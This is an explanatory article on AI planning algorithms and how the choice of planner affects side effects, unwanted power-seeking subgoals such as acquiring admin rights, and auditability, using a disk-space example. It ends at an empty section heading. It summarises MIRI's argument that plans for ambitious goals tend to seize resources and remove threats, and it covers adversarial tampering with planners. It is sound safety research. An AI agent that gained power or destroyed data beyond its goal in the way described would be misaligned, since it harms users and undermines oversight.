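# Planning algorithms and AI safety: how backward chaining, forward search, task decomposition and tree search differ in risk

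## Planning tasks and what a choice of planner can change

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to work out a course of action before taking it. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and returns a sequence of steps that leads to the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field's start to around 1966 and traces it to the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Shakey, an early robot at the Stanford Research Institute, used a planner called STRIPS to work out how to move between places, unblock doors and push objects. People have since applied planners to freight logistics, a NASA deep-space mission, the card game bridge and video games.

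A planner's user supplies the goal and the program chooses the steps, so a plan can reach the goal and still do harm on the way. Planners differ in how they find these steps. Forward search applies actions from the initial situation until the goal holds. Backward chaining starts at the goal and works out what must be true before each action that could achieve it. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner splits a task into smaller ones using a library of predefined recipes, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) samples possible futures and concentrates on those that score well. Whether the choice of planner architecture affects safety depends first on how much the task determines before any planner runs.

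### What a planning task contains

The standard way of writing a task down takes its name from Shakey's planner. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described the world with formulas of first-order logic and used a theorem prover to check whether the goal followed from them. Researchers later cut the language down to plain facts that are either true or false, and "STRIPS" now usually means this reduced language. In the version that Nguyen (2026), in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan*, sets out, a task is a tuple ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

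- F is a finite set of facts.
- I, a subset of F, is the initial state.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- G, also a subset of F, is the goal.

A state is simply the set of facts that are true at some moment. Anything missing from the set counts as false, a convention that Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, call the closed-world assumption. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), an add list add(*a*) and a delete list del(*a*). The action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and applying it produces the state

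*s*[*a*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Applying an action removes the facts on its delete list, adds the facts on its add list, and leaves all other facts unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that leads from I to a state containing G. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, which equals its length if every action costs 1.

The goal is a partial description of the desired world. It lists facts that must hold at the end, and any state that contains those facts satisfies it, whatever else has changed.

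This formalism is simple because it makes strong assumptions, which Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) list in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*. It assumes that the world has finitely many states and changes only when the planner's own agent acts, so there are no other actors and no accidents. Every action has one certain outcome, and the agent always knows the current state. Time is represented only by the order of the steps. Few if any real environments meet all of these conditions, as the textbook acknowledges. A planner's "open door" action may just assert that the door is now open, while a real robot has to identify the type of door, grasp the knob, turn it, pull, and monitor what happens. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* still defends the simplified models because they are much easier to build and use, and because the remaining errors may be acceptable if they are rare and not severe,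 a condition that matters a great deal for a safety argument.

### Freeing disk space

A very small task is enough to show most of what follows. A software agent must free space on a disk. At the start the disk holds a thesis, a cache and a running log, so I = {thesis, cache, log}, and the goal is G = {space}. The agent has four actions, each with a cost of 1:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
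|---|---|---|---|
| get-admin | none | admin | nothing |
| delete-thesis | thesis | space | thesis |
| purge-cache | admin, cache | space | cache |
| stop-log | admin, log | space | log |

Three plans reach the goal without a wasted step:

- delete-thesis, which ends in {cache, log, space}
- get-admin, then purge-cache, which ends in {thesis, log, admin, space}
- get-admin, then stop-log, which ends in {thesis, cache, admin, space}

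Strictly speaking, there are infinitely many plans, because the agent can repeat get-admin any number of times. For example, running get-admin and then delete-thesis frees space, but delete-thesis alone would too. The lecture slides *State-Space Search and the STRIPS Planner* call such a solution redundant. The three plans above are the only irredundant ones, and delete-thesis is the shortest.

The goal is also permissive. Eight of the ten states the agent can reach in this task satisfy it, including one in which the thesis, the cache and the log are all gone.

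Most people would want the agent to purge the cache, but that plan requires administrator rights, which the agent could later use for other things. The plan that needs no extra rights destroys the thesis, so even here avoiding damage conflicts with avoiding extra power.

Three safety properties could vary with the planner. Readability is how well a person can tell, from the plan and the search behind it, why each action is there. A side effect is a change that a plan makes to the world that is not part of the goal, such as the loss of the thesis. An instrumental subgoal is a condition that a plan brings about only because it helps to reach the goal, such as admin here. The dangerous ones are access, resources and staying switched on, because they help with many goals.

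### Sound, complete and optimal planners

A planner is sound if every plan it returns solves the task. It is complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists, and optimal if no other solution has a lower cost than the one it returns.

The basic searches meet the first two standards. The draft textbook chapter *State-Space Planning* proves that forward search is sound and complete, and notes that an analogous proof works for backward search. Forward search leaves open which applicable action to try next, and the chapter also proves the stronger result that every solution to the task can be produced by some series of these choices. The algorithm itself therefore rules out no solution, and any preference for one plan over another comes from rules that an engineer adds.

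Such rules can change the outcome a lot, as they did in STRIPS, the planner on Shakey. (The STRIPS language is still standard, but the algorithm is not.) To keep the search small, the algorithm worked only on the preconditions of the action it had most recently added. Once it could execute an action, it added that action to the plan and never went back on it. These shortcuts made it incomplete. It cannot find a plan for swapping the values of two variables, which *State-Space Planning* describes as one of the first problems a programmer learns to solve. On the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three stacked containers, its best plans take ten steps where six are enough, because it finishes one part of the goal and then has to undo it to achieve the other.

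Optimality takes the most computation to guarantee. Even deciding whether a task has any plan is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the number of possible actions grows quickly in practice. In a freight example from Aiello and Georgievski, 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations give 45 million versions of the "load" action alone. Many planners therefore look for a decent plan rather than an optimal one. Planners usually guide their search with a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the forward-search algorithm A\* returns an optimal plan, as Chen and colleagues explain. Greedy best-first search, which always expands the state that looks closest to the goal, tends to be faster but doesn't guarantee an optimal plan. *Analysis of Optimality of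 Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) takes as its baselines LAMA-2011, which trades optimality for speed, and a version of A\* that guarantees optimal plans when it terminates.

That paper scores a valid plan by its optimality gap, the extra cost divided by the lowest possible cost. Delete-thesis scores 0, the best possible score. Getting administrator rights and purging the cache scores 1, because its cost is twice the minimum. The owner of the thesis would choose the second plan, but optimality depends only on the task as it was written down.

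### Why the planner might not matter

One can argue almost directly from the definitions that a planner's architecture makes no difference to how good its plans are. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) defines the set of all solutions to a task from its facts, actions, initial state and goal. Neither this definition nor the definition of cost refers to a planner. A sound planner can only return a member of this set. A complete planner returns a member whenever the set isn't empty, and an optimal one returns a member with the lowest cost. Two planners that are sound, complete and optimal must therefore return plans of equal cost on every solvable task, however differently they search.

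On the disk-space task, all optimal planners must return the same plan, which deletes the thesis, because only one plan has the lowest cost. Replacing one optimal planner with another therefore doesn't help, but changing the task does, either by adding the thesis to the goal, so that G = {space, thesis}, or by raising the cost of delete-thesis above 2.

Researchers who build explanations for plans rely on the same independence. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, observe that most methods in their field ignore the algorithm, since anyone who has the model of the task can evaluate a solution without knowing how the planner found it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes the same point for systems that mix discrete and continuous change. Similarly, the program VAL needs only the task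 and the plan to check whether the plan is executable and reaches the goal. Checking optimality is harder, because it requires showing that no better plan exists. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes planners that output a certificate of optimality, which an independent party can verify. One requirement it lists is that many different planning algorithms should be able to produce such certificates efficiently.

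The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, makes a bolder version of the argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). The essay attributes the danger of very capable AI to action sequences that push the world into some hard-to-reach state, not to something murky about "agents". Its example is a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, where all we know about the plan is that it would achieve a hugely ambitious technological goal. The essay argues that executing this plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans that gather resources and remove threats are more likely to succeed.

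MIRI's claim about what most successful plans for very hard tasks contain goes well beyond what the definitions support. The formal argument is about cost, and it holds for any task with a solution. The thought experiment doesn't establish MIRI's claim by itself. Its random draw, weighted by length, is itself a planner, and a different way of picking plans would give different odds of disaster. The essay more or less grants this when it calls for "cognitive machinery that somehow samples from a much narrower space of plans", though it holds that nobody yet knows how to build it.

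### Where architecture can still matter

The formal argument is valid, but it shows only that sound, complete and optimal planners produce plans of equal cost, as the task defines cost. This leaves five ways the choice of planner can still matter.

- Tie-breaking: when several plans share the lowest cost, as the cache plan and the log plan do once the thesis is part of the goal, the planner's internal ordering decides which of them the agent carries out.
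- Stopping at the first adequate plan: a planner that accepts any solution returns the one its search happens to meet first, and different searches meet them in different orders.
- A restricted plan space: a planner that considers only some of the valid plans, because of its recipes or its pruning rules, can never return the others, whether they are harmful or harmless.
- Errors in the model or the evaluator: when the description of an action is wrong, or the function that scores states during the search is, planners can differ in how often the mistake ends up choosing the plan.
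- The record the search leaves: two planners can return the same plan and leave behind very different evidence of how they arrived at it.

When a planner rates two options equally, the rule it uses to break the tie has nothing to do with harm. If two routes to the same state tie, a typical A\* implementation keeps the older one, according to Ghallab and colleagues, and breadth-first search may take the leftmost candidate. The choice between purging a cache and switching off a log is then nearly arbitrary, even though an agent that switches off logs is worse to have around. One remedy is to let a person or another program choose the plan. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) describes planners that make this possible by listing the *k* shortest plans, or all plans up to some length. In the original disk-space task, five plans have at most two actions: the three irredundant plans, and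 two that add a pointless get-admin to delete-thesis.

Choosing a different planner does not necessarily protect against errors in the model. Suppose purge-cache would also delete the thesis, but the model omits this effect. Even if the goal includes keeping the thesis, every sound planner would accept the cache plan as valid, because they all use the same faulty model. The choice of planner matters more clearly when the error is in part of the planner, such as a heuristic or a trained network that scores states. The search method then affects how many flawed scores the planner encounters and how strongly it selects for the highest ones.

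Chakraborti and colleagues see explanations of the algorithm, including its search record, as useful to algorithm designers but not to end users or the people who write the task descriptions. That seems fair for someone who only wants to know why a delivery will be late. But their list of audiences omits safety auditors, who may need to know which harmful plans the search considered and why it rejected them.

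## Forward search and backward chaining

The record of a search consists of nodes, the partial results a planner builds on its way to a plan. Each node is a complete situation in forward search and a list of facts still needed in backward chaining. On the disk-space task, this difference determines whether the record shows the loss of the thesis.

### Forward search

In forward search, or progression, each node holds a state and the sequence of actions that leads to it. The planner keeps a list of nodes it hasn't examined yet, the frontier, which at first contains only the initial state with an empty plan. It then repeats four steps, which Ghallab and colleagues set out in roughly this form:

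1. Take a node off the frontier.
2. If its state contains every goal fact, return its actions as the plan.
3. Otherwise, apply each applicable action to the state, creating one new node per action.
4. Throw out nodes that aren't worth keeping, such as repeats of an earlier state, and put the rest on the frontier.

If the frontier becomes empty, the task has no solution. Forward planners differ mainly in steps 1 and 4. Breadth-first search takes the node with the shortest plan. Depth-first search follows one line of actions as far as it goes before backing up. A\* takes the node with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost.

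On the disk-space task, breadth-first search starts from {thesis, cache, log}. Only get-admin and delete-thesis are applicable, because purge-cache and stop-log need administrator rights. Get-admin leads to {thesis, cache, log, admin}, and delete-thesis leads to {cache, log, space}. If the planner tries actions in the order get-admin, delete-thesis, purge-cache, stop-log, it expands the get-admin node next and reaches three more states, one for each way of freeing space. It then finds the goal in {cache, log, space} and returns delete-thesis. The search has already generated {thesis, log, admin, space}, the result of purging the cache, but that node is further back in the frontier because its plan is longer.

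Depth-first search with the same ordering does worse. It takes get-admin, discards a second get-admin because it changes nothing, and then tries delete-thesis, which reaches the goal. The resulting plan acquires administrator rights it never uses and deletes the thesis. Both searches are sound and complete, so requiring those two properties would not have ruled out this plan.

### Backward chaining

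In backward chaining, or regression, each node is a subgoal φ, a set of facts that would be enough for the rest of the plan to work. The first node is the goal itself. To extend the plan, the planner picks an action *a* to go immediately before the steps it already has, and computes what must hold before *a*:

R(φ, *a*) = (φ \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*), undefined if *a* deletes any fact in φ.

The rule drops the facts that *a* supplies and adds the facts that *a* requires. It assumes that no action both adds and deletes the same fact. The rule works because, in any state that contains R(φ, *a*), the action *a* is applicable and leads to a state that contains φ (Suda, 2013, *Duality in STRIPS planning*). The undefined case excludes actions that would undo something the later steps rely on.

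Planners normally also require *a* to be relevant, meaning it adds at least one fact in φ. Regressing through an irrelevant action either leaves the subgoal unchanged or makes it harder to meet. Suda notes that dropping this condition makes the search less efficient but not incorrect. The search ends when the initial state contains every fact in the current subgoal.

From {space}, three actions are relevant:

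- Regressing through delete-thesis gives {thesis}. The initial state contains the thesis, so delete-thesis is already a complete plan.
- Regressing through purge-cache gives {admin, cache}. The agent doesn't have administrator rights at the start, so the planner regresses again through get-admin and reaches {cache}, which the initial state contains.
- Regressing through stop-log gives {admin, log}, and get-admin then reduces this to {log}.

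Including {space}, these six nodes make up the whole search space, and they yield exactly the three irredundant plans. The wasteful plan from depth-first forward search can't arise, because nothing in {thesis} requires administrator rights. But backward chaining doesn't always avoid pointless steps. In an example from Ghallab and colleagues, the search explores driving a robot away from a dock and straight back, and only a check for repeated subgoals rules this out.

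### What a node shows

The table compares the nodes that each action produces in a single step.

| Action | Forward, from the initial state | Backward, from {space} | Backward, from {space, thesis} |
|---|---|---|---|
| get-admin | {thesis, cache, log, admin} | not relevant | not relevant |
| delete-thesis | {cache, log, space} | {thesis} | undefined |
| purge-cache | not applicable | {admin, cache} | {admin, cache, thesis} |
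| stop-log | not applicable | {admin, log} | {admin, log, thesis} |

The backward node {thesis} means only that the thesis must exist before the agent acts. It doesn't indicate that the thesis will be gone afterwards. The forward node {cache, log, space} shows the loss, because a forward node is a complete state in which any missing fact is false. It shows all the damage that the model describes and no other damage.

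Forward nodes show less than backward nodes about why a condition is present. In the forward node {thesis, cache, log, admin}, the agent has administrator rights, but the planner generated that node only because get-admin was applicable. In the backward node {admin, cache}, admin is present because purge-cache requires it, and the path back to the goal shows what purge-cache is for.

Both gaps can be filled once the plan is finished. Anyone can run a backward plan forward from the initial state to see what it destroys, or look up the delete lists of its actions. They can also go through a forward plan to work out which step supplies what. The difference matters most for checks that run during the search, because a backward planner has not yet connected its steps to the initial state and so has no complete state to inspect.

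The notation can hide this difference. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, point out that the same set of facts represents a single state in forward search and a collection of states in backward search. As a forward state, {space} means that there is free disk space but no thesis, cache, log or administrator rights. As a backward subgoal, it covers all 16 combinations of the other four facts, with or without a thesis.

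Adding the thesis to the goal makes regression through delete-thesis undefined at the first step of the backward search, because the action deletes a fact in {space, thesis}. The two remaining options keep the thesis in every subgoal back to the initial state, so no action that deletes it can enter the plan. Forward search with the same goal also returns a plan that keeps the thesis, but it can still visit states without one. Five of the ten reachable states are such dead ends, since no action restores a deleted thesis.

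Backward search also wastes effort, because it generates subgoals that describe impossible situations. Bonet and Geffner give an example with toy blocks, where the goal is to have block c on block d and block a on block b. Working backward through the action "move a from d to b" produces a subgoal in which a and c both sit directly on d, where only one block fits. A planner needs an extra mechanism to recognise such subgoals, and the one Bonet and Geffner used caught only some of them.

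### Heuristics and the delete relaxation

Larger tasks have too many nodes to examine one by one, so planners rely on heuristics. The most influential way to compute a heuristic automatically is the delete relaxation, in which actions add facts but never remove any. The relaxed task is easier because a fact stays true once an action makes it true. Every real plan also works in the relaxed task, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one.

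The relaxation leaves out exactly the effects that destroy things. For the goal {space, thesis}, one step is enough in the relaxed task, because delete-thesis creates free space and the thesis stays where it is. In the real task, the agent needs two steps, get-admin and then either purge-cache or stop-log.

Finding the cheapest relaxed plan is itself NP-hard, so planners approximate it. Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP estimates a cost *g*(*p*) for each fact *p* separately, counting from a state *s*:

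*g*(*p*) = 0 if *p* is in *s*, and otherwise the minimum, over all actions *a* that add *p*, of 1 + *g*(pre(*a*)).

HSP estimates the number of steps needed to reach a set of facts by adding the estimates for each fact. The sum can be too high, for instance when one action achieves two facts and is counted twice. In the initial state of the disk-space task, *g*(thesis) is 0. Freeing space takes an estimated one step through delete-thesis and two through purge-cache, so *g*(space) is 1 and the estimate for {space, thesis} is again one step.

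The effect of this error depends on the search algorithm. A\* remains optimal when its estimate is the cost of the cheapest relaxed plan, and it still finds a two-step plan that spares the thesis. A greedy planner using HSP's estimate also solves this small task. The relaxation ignores only future deletions, so the state after delete-thesis, {cache, log, space}, no longer contains the thesis. No action can add the thesis, so its estimated cost is infinite and the planner turns to get-admin.

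Shortcuts built on the relaxation can do more harm. Ghallab and colleagues describe one that saves time by discarding every action that appears in no relaxed solution. The planner extracts these solutions from a layered graph, which it stops building as soon as all the goal facts appear. For {space, thesis}, that happens after one layer. Delete-thesis is the only action in that layer that supplies free space, so the rule would keep it and discard get-admin, the only safe first step. A planner that applied the rule strictly would hit a dead end and have to start again without it. FF (Fast-Forward), a forward planner from 2001, has this kind of fallback. It switches to best-first search when its quick first search fails.

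None of this protects the thesis under the original goal, {space}. The estimate drops to 0 after delete-thesis but stays at 1 after get-admin, so a greedy planner deletes the thesis immediately.

### Partial-order planning

Another family of planners deals with destructive effects explicitly. It grew out of means-ends analysis, which the General Problem Solver used in the late 1950s and STRIPS later used on Shakey. The program finds a difference between the current state and the goal, picks an action that would remove that difference, and treats the action's unmet preconditions as new goals. Pollock's *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998) traces the basic idea of working back through subgoals at least to Aristotle.

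When a goal has several parts, a planner can rarely find one action that achieves all of them, so it plans for each part and combines the plans. Pollock explains that two plans that each work alone can undo each other's results when combined.

The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, the puzzle that STRIPS solved wastefully. In the usual version, block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B. If it starts by putting B on C, A ends up under both blocks. The three-move solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Because B has to be moved between the two moves that get A onto B, a planner that finishes one part of the goal before starting the other can't find this solution.

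Partial-order planners solve this by leaving the order of steps open for as long as they can. They search through incomplete plans instead of states. The search begins with a dummy start step, whose effects are the initial state, and a dummy end step, whose preconditions are the goal. The planner then repairs two kinds of flaw until none is left.

An open condition is a precondition that no step supplies yet. The planner picks a step that makes the precondition true, either by adding a new step or by using one already in the plan. It records a causal link from that step to the step that needs the precondition, and orders the first before the second.

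A threat is a step that deletes a linked fact and could fall between the link's two ends. The planner removes it by ordering the threatening step before the supplier or after the consumer. If neither is possible, it backtracks to an earlier choice. (Planners whose steps contain variables have a third remedy, which is to require that two variables stand for different objects.)

In the Sussman anomaly, two threats determine the order of the moves. Putting A on B would cover B, which must be clear before it can be moved onto C, so B has to go onto C first. Putting B on C would cover C, which must be clear before it can be moved off A, so C has to go to the table before B is moved.

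The disk-space task with the goal {space, thesis} can produce a threat that no ordering of the steps removes. The start step supplies the thesis and the end step needs it, so a causal link for the thesis spans the whole plan. Suppose the planner picks delete-thesis to supply space. This step threatens the link, and it can't go before the start step or after the end step, so the planner backtracks and picks purge-cache instead. Purge-cache needs admin and cache. A new get-admin step supplies admin, the start step supplies cache, and no threats remain.

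When the goal is {space}, no causal link protects the thesis throughout the plan, so delete-thesis does not count as a threat. Causal links protect only the facts that the plan needs. Researchers have since extended the idea of a threat to include facts that the user cares about but the plan doesn't need.

Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, in the mid-1970s, was one of the first planners to search through partial plans. NONLIN followed in 1977 and recorded which step supplied which fact. In 1991, SNLP used causal links to ensure it never generated the same partial plan twice. A year later, UCPOP added conditional effects and effects on whole classes of objects, such as deleting every file in a folder. Without such effects, a planner's model of a computer would understate how much a single action can destroy.

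These planners assume that a program can work out whether a threat exists. Pollock argues that this assumption may fail for an agent in a complex environment, where the consequences of an action can depend on anything the agent knows. He proposes that such an agent accept a combined plan provisionally and withdraw it if it discovers interference. That seems right for real-world use, but it means a plan with no known threats may still contain one.

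### Why forward search took over

Bonet and Geffner write that before the late 1990s, planning researchers favored divide-and-conquer methods and searching through plans over searching through states. Graphplan and planners based on logical satisfiability, which encode a task in special structures and search those for a solution, then proved orders of magnitude faster than earlier approaches. In 1998, HSP, a plain forward search planner guided by an automatically generated heuristic, entered the first international planning competition. It solved 82 of the 140 problems in the first round, while its three rivals each solved 63 or 64, though it often took longer or returned longer plans. According to Ghallab and colleagues, HSP disproved the long-held assumption that good heuristics had to be designed separately for each kind of task.

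Bonet and Geffner also ran something close to a controlled comparison of search direction. Their planners HSP2 and HSPr use the same best-first search and the same way of estimating costs, but HSP2 searches forward and HSPr backward. HSPr generates nodes six to seven times faster because it always searches back toward the same initial state, so it can compute the cost of each fact once and reuse it. HSP2 recomputes the costs in every new state, which takes over 80% of its time.

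This helped in some domains. On logistics problems, HSPr needed about a quarter of the time HSP2 did, though its plans were often longer. On Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, it was faster and all its plans were better. On the Tower of Hanoi, it solved only the three smallest of six problems, while HSP2 solved all six. Bonet and Geffner attribute such failures to two causes. Backward search produced impossible subgoals that HSPr did not detect, and HSPr never corrected its early errors because it never recomputed its cost estimates.

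The experiment measured speed and plan length, not safety. But it shows that search direction alone can change which plan a planner returns when the planner doesn't guarantee an optimal one.

Partial-order planners search a space of partial plans, which contain no states, so heuristics that start from a state don't apply directly. The space is also usually infinite, because the planner can keep adding steps, and a greedy search can go on indefinitely without finding a solution. Ghallab and colleagues report that most researchers abandoned this approach for standard competition problems. It is still used in combination with task decomposition and in planning with time, where leaving the order of steps open until execution is useful.

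Suda proves that every STRIPS task has a dual on which forward search does exactly what backward search does on the original, so backward search is not inferior in principle. The dual's initial state contains all the facts outside the original goal, its goal contains all the facts outside the original initial state, and each action's preconditions are swapped with its delete list. On the dual of the disk-space task, forward search starts from {thesis, cache, log, admin}, and delete-thesis takes it to {cache, log, admin, space}. That state contains every fact except the thesis, so it is the complement of the backward node {thesis}. The two searches are equivalent for a computer, but few people would find the complement as easy to read.

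Suda then ran three planners on 1,564 competition problems and their duals, allowing three minutes for each. FF solved 1,009 of the originals and 136 of the duals. It solved 682 duals after he added a test for actions that achieve nothing new and a way to exploit regularities that hold backward from the goal. He concludes that the measured differences between the two directions come from asymmetries in the benchmark tasks and aren't inherent in the searches. The proof depends on the simplicity of STRIPS and doesn't carry over directly to tasks with negative goals or preconditions.

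In their 2024 survey, Chen and colleagues describe heuristic search as a state-of-the-art technique. Planners use A\* when the plan must be optimal, and greedy best-first search, often with FF's heuristic, when it need not be. Some planners also favour states containing combinations of facts that haven't appeared earlier in the search.

Modern forward planners still do a good deal of backward chaining. To evaluate a state, FF's heuristic first works forward until all the goal facts appear, then works backward to extract a relaxed plan. The backward pass uses the regression rule without the check for deletions that would have excluded delete-thesis.

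### Tampering with the task

*Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) also bears on how much the algorithm matters. It let an adversary remove a few of a planner's available actions and measured how often this raised the plan's cost or left the task unsolvable. Testing every possible removal would take too many runs of the planner, so the adversary solved many small tasks by brute force, stored the local pattern of states around each damaging removal, and looked for the same patterns in larger tasks.

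One set of experiments used D\* Lite, a route-finding algorithm for robots, in randomly generated mazes. The adversary removed actions by placing walls while the agent was moving. A single wall succeeded in 66.9% of cases when the adversary knew the agent's heuristic and next move, and in 60.4% when it knew neither. With two walls, the success rate was about 83% in both conditions.

The other set used Fast Downward, a forward planner that was the basis for two winning entries in an international competition. Here the adversary removed actions before planning began. With up to four removals, the attack succeeded on at least 70% of problems in six of the seven domains, and on every problem in two of them. The exception was a domain about moving data between servers, for which the paper gives both 42% and 58%. Vie and colleagues attribute such differences to the structure of the goal. If the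 goal splits into independent parts, losing an action disrupts the plan for only one of them.

The paper also says that a preliminary analysis of other planners suggests vulnerability depends more on the task instance than on the algorithm. It gives no data for this and leaves the analysis to future work. Its experiments can't show which matters more, because D\* Lite ran only on mazes and Fast Downward only on the other domains.

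The remark is plausible for attacks that make a task unsolvable. If the goal is {space, thesis} and the adversary removes get-admin, no plan exists, so no sound planner can return one. For attacks meant to raise plan cost, the paper's results suggest that the algorithm matters too. In the server domain, removing six actions lowered the average plan cost, apparently because Fast Downward then searched areas it had wrongly neglected. This can't happen with an optimal planner, since removing actions never lowers the minimum cost.

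Higher plan cost is also a poor measure of harm. If the goal is just {space} and the adversary removes the delete-thesis action, the lowest-cost plan goes from one step to two. The paper's measure counts this attack as a success, even though it prevents the planner from deleting the thesis.

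## Hierarchical task networks

An engineer can stop a planner from deleting the thesis by removing delete-thesis from the list of actions. An HTN planner can provide the same protection with delete-thesis still on the list, because it uses an action only where a recipe includes it. Planning researchers call these recipes methods, and a set of them a library.

### Tasks, methods and decomposition

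The user of an HTN planner gives it a task to carry out, such as free-space, instead of a goal to make true. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) point out in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* that buying a house achieves the goal of having one but doesn't carry out the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to express as a goal because it ends where it started.

A primitive task corresponds to a single action. A compound task has to be split into subtasks, and each method describes one way to do that. A method specifies the compound task, the preconditions for splitting it, and the subtasks that replace it.

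SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner), from 1999, is the model for many later systems. It keeps track of the current state, an ordered list of tasks still to do, and the plan so far, and it repeats three steps:

1. If the task list is empty, return the plan.
2. If the first task is primitive, apply its action to the state, add it to the plan and cross the task off. If the action isn't applicable, go back to an earlier choice of method.
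3. If the first task is compound, pick a method whose preconditions hold and put its subtasks at the front of the list in place of the task. If there is no such method, go back.

Suppose the library for the disk-space task contains one method, which splits free-space into get-admin and purge-cache. SHOP then works as follows:

| Tasks still to do | State | Plan so far |
|---|---|---|
| free-space | {thesis, cache, log} | empty |
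| get-admin, purge-cache | {thesis, cache, log} | empty |
| purge-cache | {thesis, cache, log, admin} | get-admin |
| none | {thesis, log, admin, space} | get-admin, purge-cache |

Delete-thesis would free space in one step from the initial state, but SHOP never tries it because no method includes it. If the cache were already gone, SHOP would report failure, while forward search would delete the thesis. SHOP is therefore neither optimal nor complete for the original task, so the argument that all sound, complete and optimal planners return equally good plans doesn't apply to it.

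Suppose someone adds a second method for free-space, which removes the largest file, and that file is the thesis. The library now allows a plan that deletes the thesis, though whether SHOP returns that plan may depend on the order in which it tries the methods. If it tries the old method first, the thesis survives as long as there is a cache to purge, but if it tries the new one first, the plan deletes the thesis even when there is a cache. The new method never mentions the thesis, so a reviewer could easily approve it.

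### What a library guarantees

Every action in an HTN plan comes either from the user's original task list or from a method that the planner reached by splitting those tasks. A simple safety check is therefore to list the user's tasks, the subtasks in all their methods, the subtasks of those, and so on until nothing new appears. If delete-thesis isn't on the resulting list, no plan from this library for those tasks can contain it, whatever the initial state.

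Erol and colleagues present this as a deliberate feature, since it lets the user rule out action sequences that would reach the goal in an unacceptable way. In their example, an agent without a driver's licence has to get to New York. A STRIPS planner might have the agent learn to drive and get a licence. In an HTN library, the user can instead restrict the driving method to agents that already have a licence.

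The same technique works on the disk-space task. If the method lists admin as a precondition instead of get-admin as a subtask, the agent purges the cache when it already has administrator rights and otherwise does nothing. A library can therefore limit which powers an agent acquires as well as what it destroys.

A method library guarantees only which actions a plan can contain, so it doesn't protect against effects that the model leaves out. Safety then depends on whether the people who write the methods can foresee what each one will do in states that nobody has described yet.

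Writing correct methods is hard, even for experts. SHOP was disqualified from the 2000 planning competition after its developers made an error in the methods for one domain, as Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues (2013) recount in *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy*. The planner returned plans that didn't solve the competition's problems. In standard HTN planning, methods alone define a compound task, so the planner has no separate description of the intended result to check a plan against.

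*An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) reports that the disqualification led to a dispute about whether giving a planner such detailed knowledge counts as cheating. Critics objected that the library already contains much of the solution. This is an advantage for safety, because a person can review that part before the planner runs.

### Recursive methods

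A method may include its own task among its subtasks. For example, a task make-room might have two methods, one that does nothing if there is enough space and another that deletes the largest file and then calls make-room again. An author who tests this on a disk full of caches will see it delete a cache or two and stop. If a user later asks for more space than the caches take up, the same methods will also delete the logs and then the thesis.

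The protection comes from the particular method library rather than from HTN planning itself, because recursive methods can remove the restriction entirely. Erol and colleagues show how to turn any STRIPS task into an HTN problem with a single compound task. For each action, one method performs the action and then calls the compound task again, and a final method ends the sequence. This library can generate every executable sequence of actions, and the original goal becomes a condition on the final state. For the disk-space task, it would allow every plan that forward search can find, including delete-thesis.

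Erol and colleagues also prove that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than STRIPS planning. The solutions to a STRIPS task always form a regular language, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, whereas the solutions to an HTN problem can form any context-free language or the overlap of two. For example, a library can require an agent to restart logging exactly as many times as it stopped it, with no limit on the number. A STRIPS task can't have exactly those plans as its solutions, because its finite set of facts can't record an unlimited count.

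Because HTNs are this expressive, no algorithm can determine, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. This holds even when each method has at most two subtasks in a fixed order. The proof uses two top-level tasks whose steps can interleave. Each task generates words from its own context-free grammar, and the actions force the second task's word to match the first task's word, letter by letter. A plan exists only if the two grammars have a word in common, which is known to be undecidable.

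The result also limits what an auditor can find out about a library. If we add an always-applicable harmful action as the last step of any HTN problem, a plan containing that action exists exactly when the original problem has a plan. No algorithm can therefore always tell whether a library can produce a given harmful action. Exhaustive search will eventually find a harmful plan if one exists, but if none exists, it may run forever without confirming that.

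Listing every reachable subtask still works as a check, but it can give false alarms. It flags any library in which delete-thesis is reachable, even if preconditions prevent every plan from using it. Exact answers are possible for restricted libraries, because plan existence is decidable if the methods contain no recursion or if all tasks have a fixed order, as in SHOP. For fixed-order problems without variables, deciding this takes at most exponential time.

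Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, show how easily a library can lose decidability. They start from libraries in which each method has at most one compound subtask, which must come last. Deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete, as in STRIPS. It stays PSPACE-complete if some methods put the compound subtask first instead, or if the user may start with several compound tasks in no fixed order, but allowing both makes it undecidable. An engineer could therefore make two changes that are harmless separately and end up with a library that nobody can fully check.

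### Planners that go beyond their library

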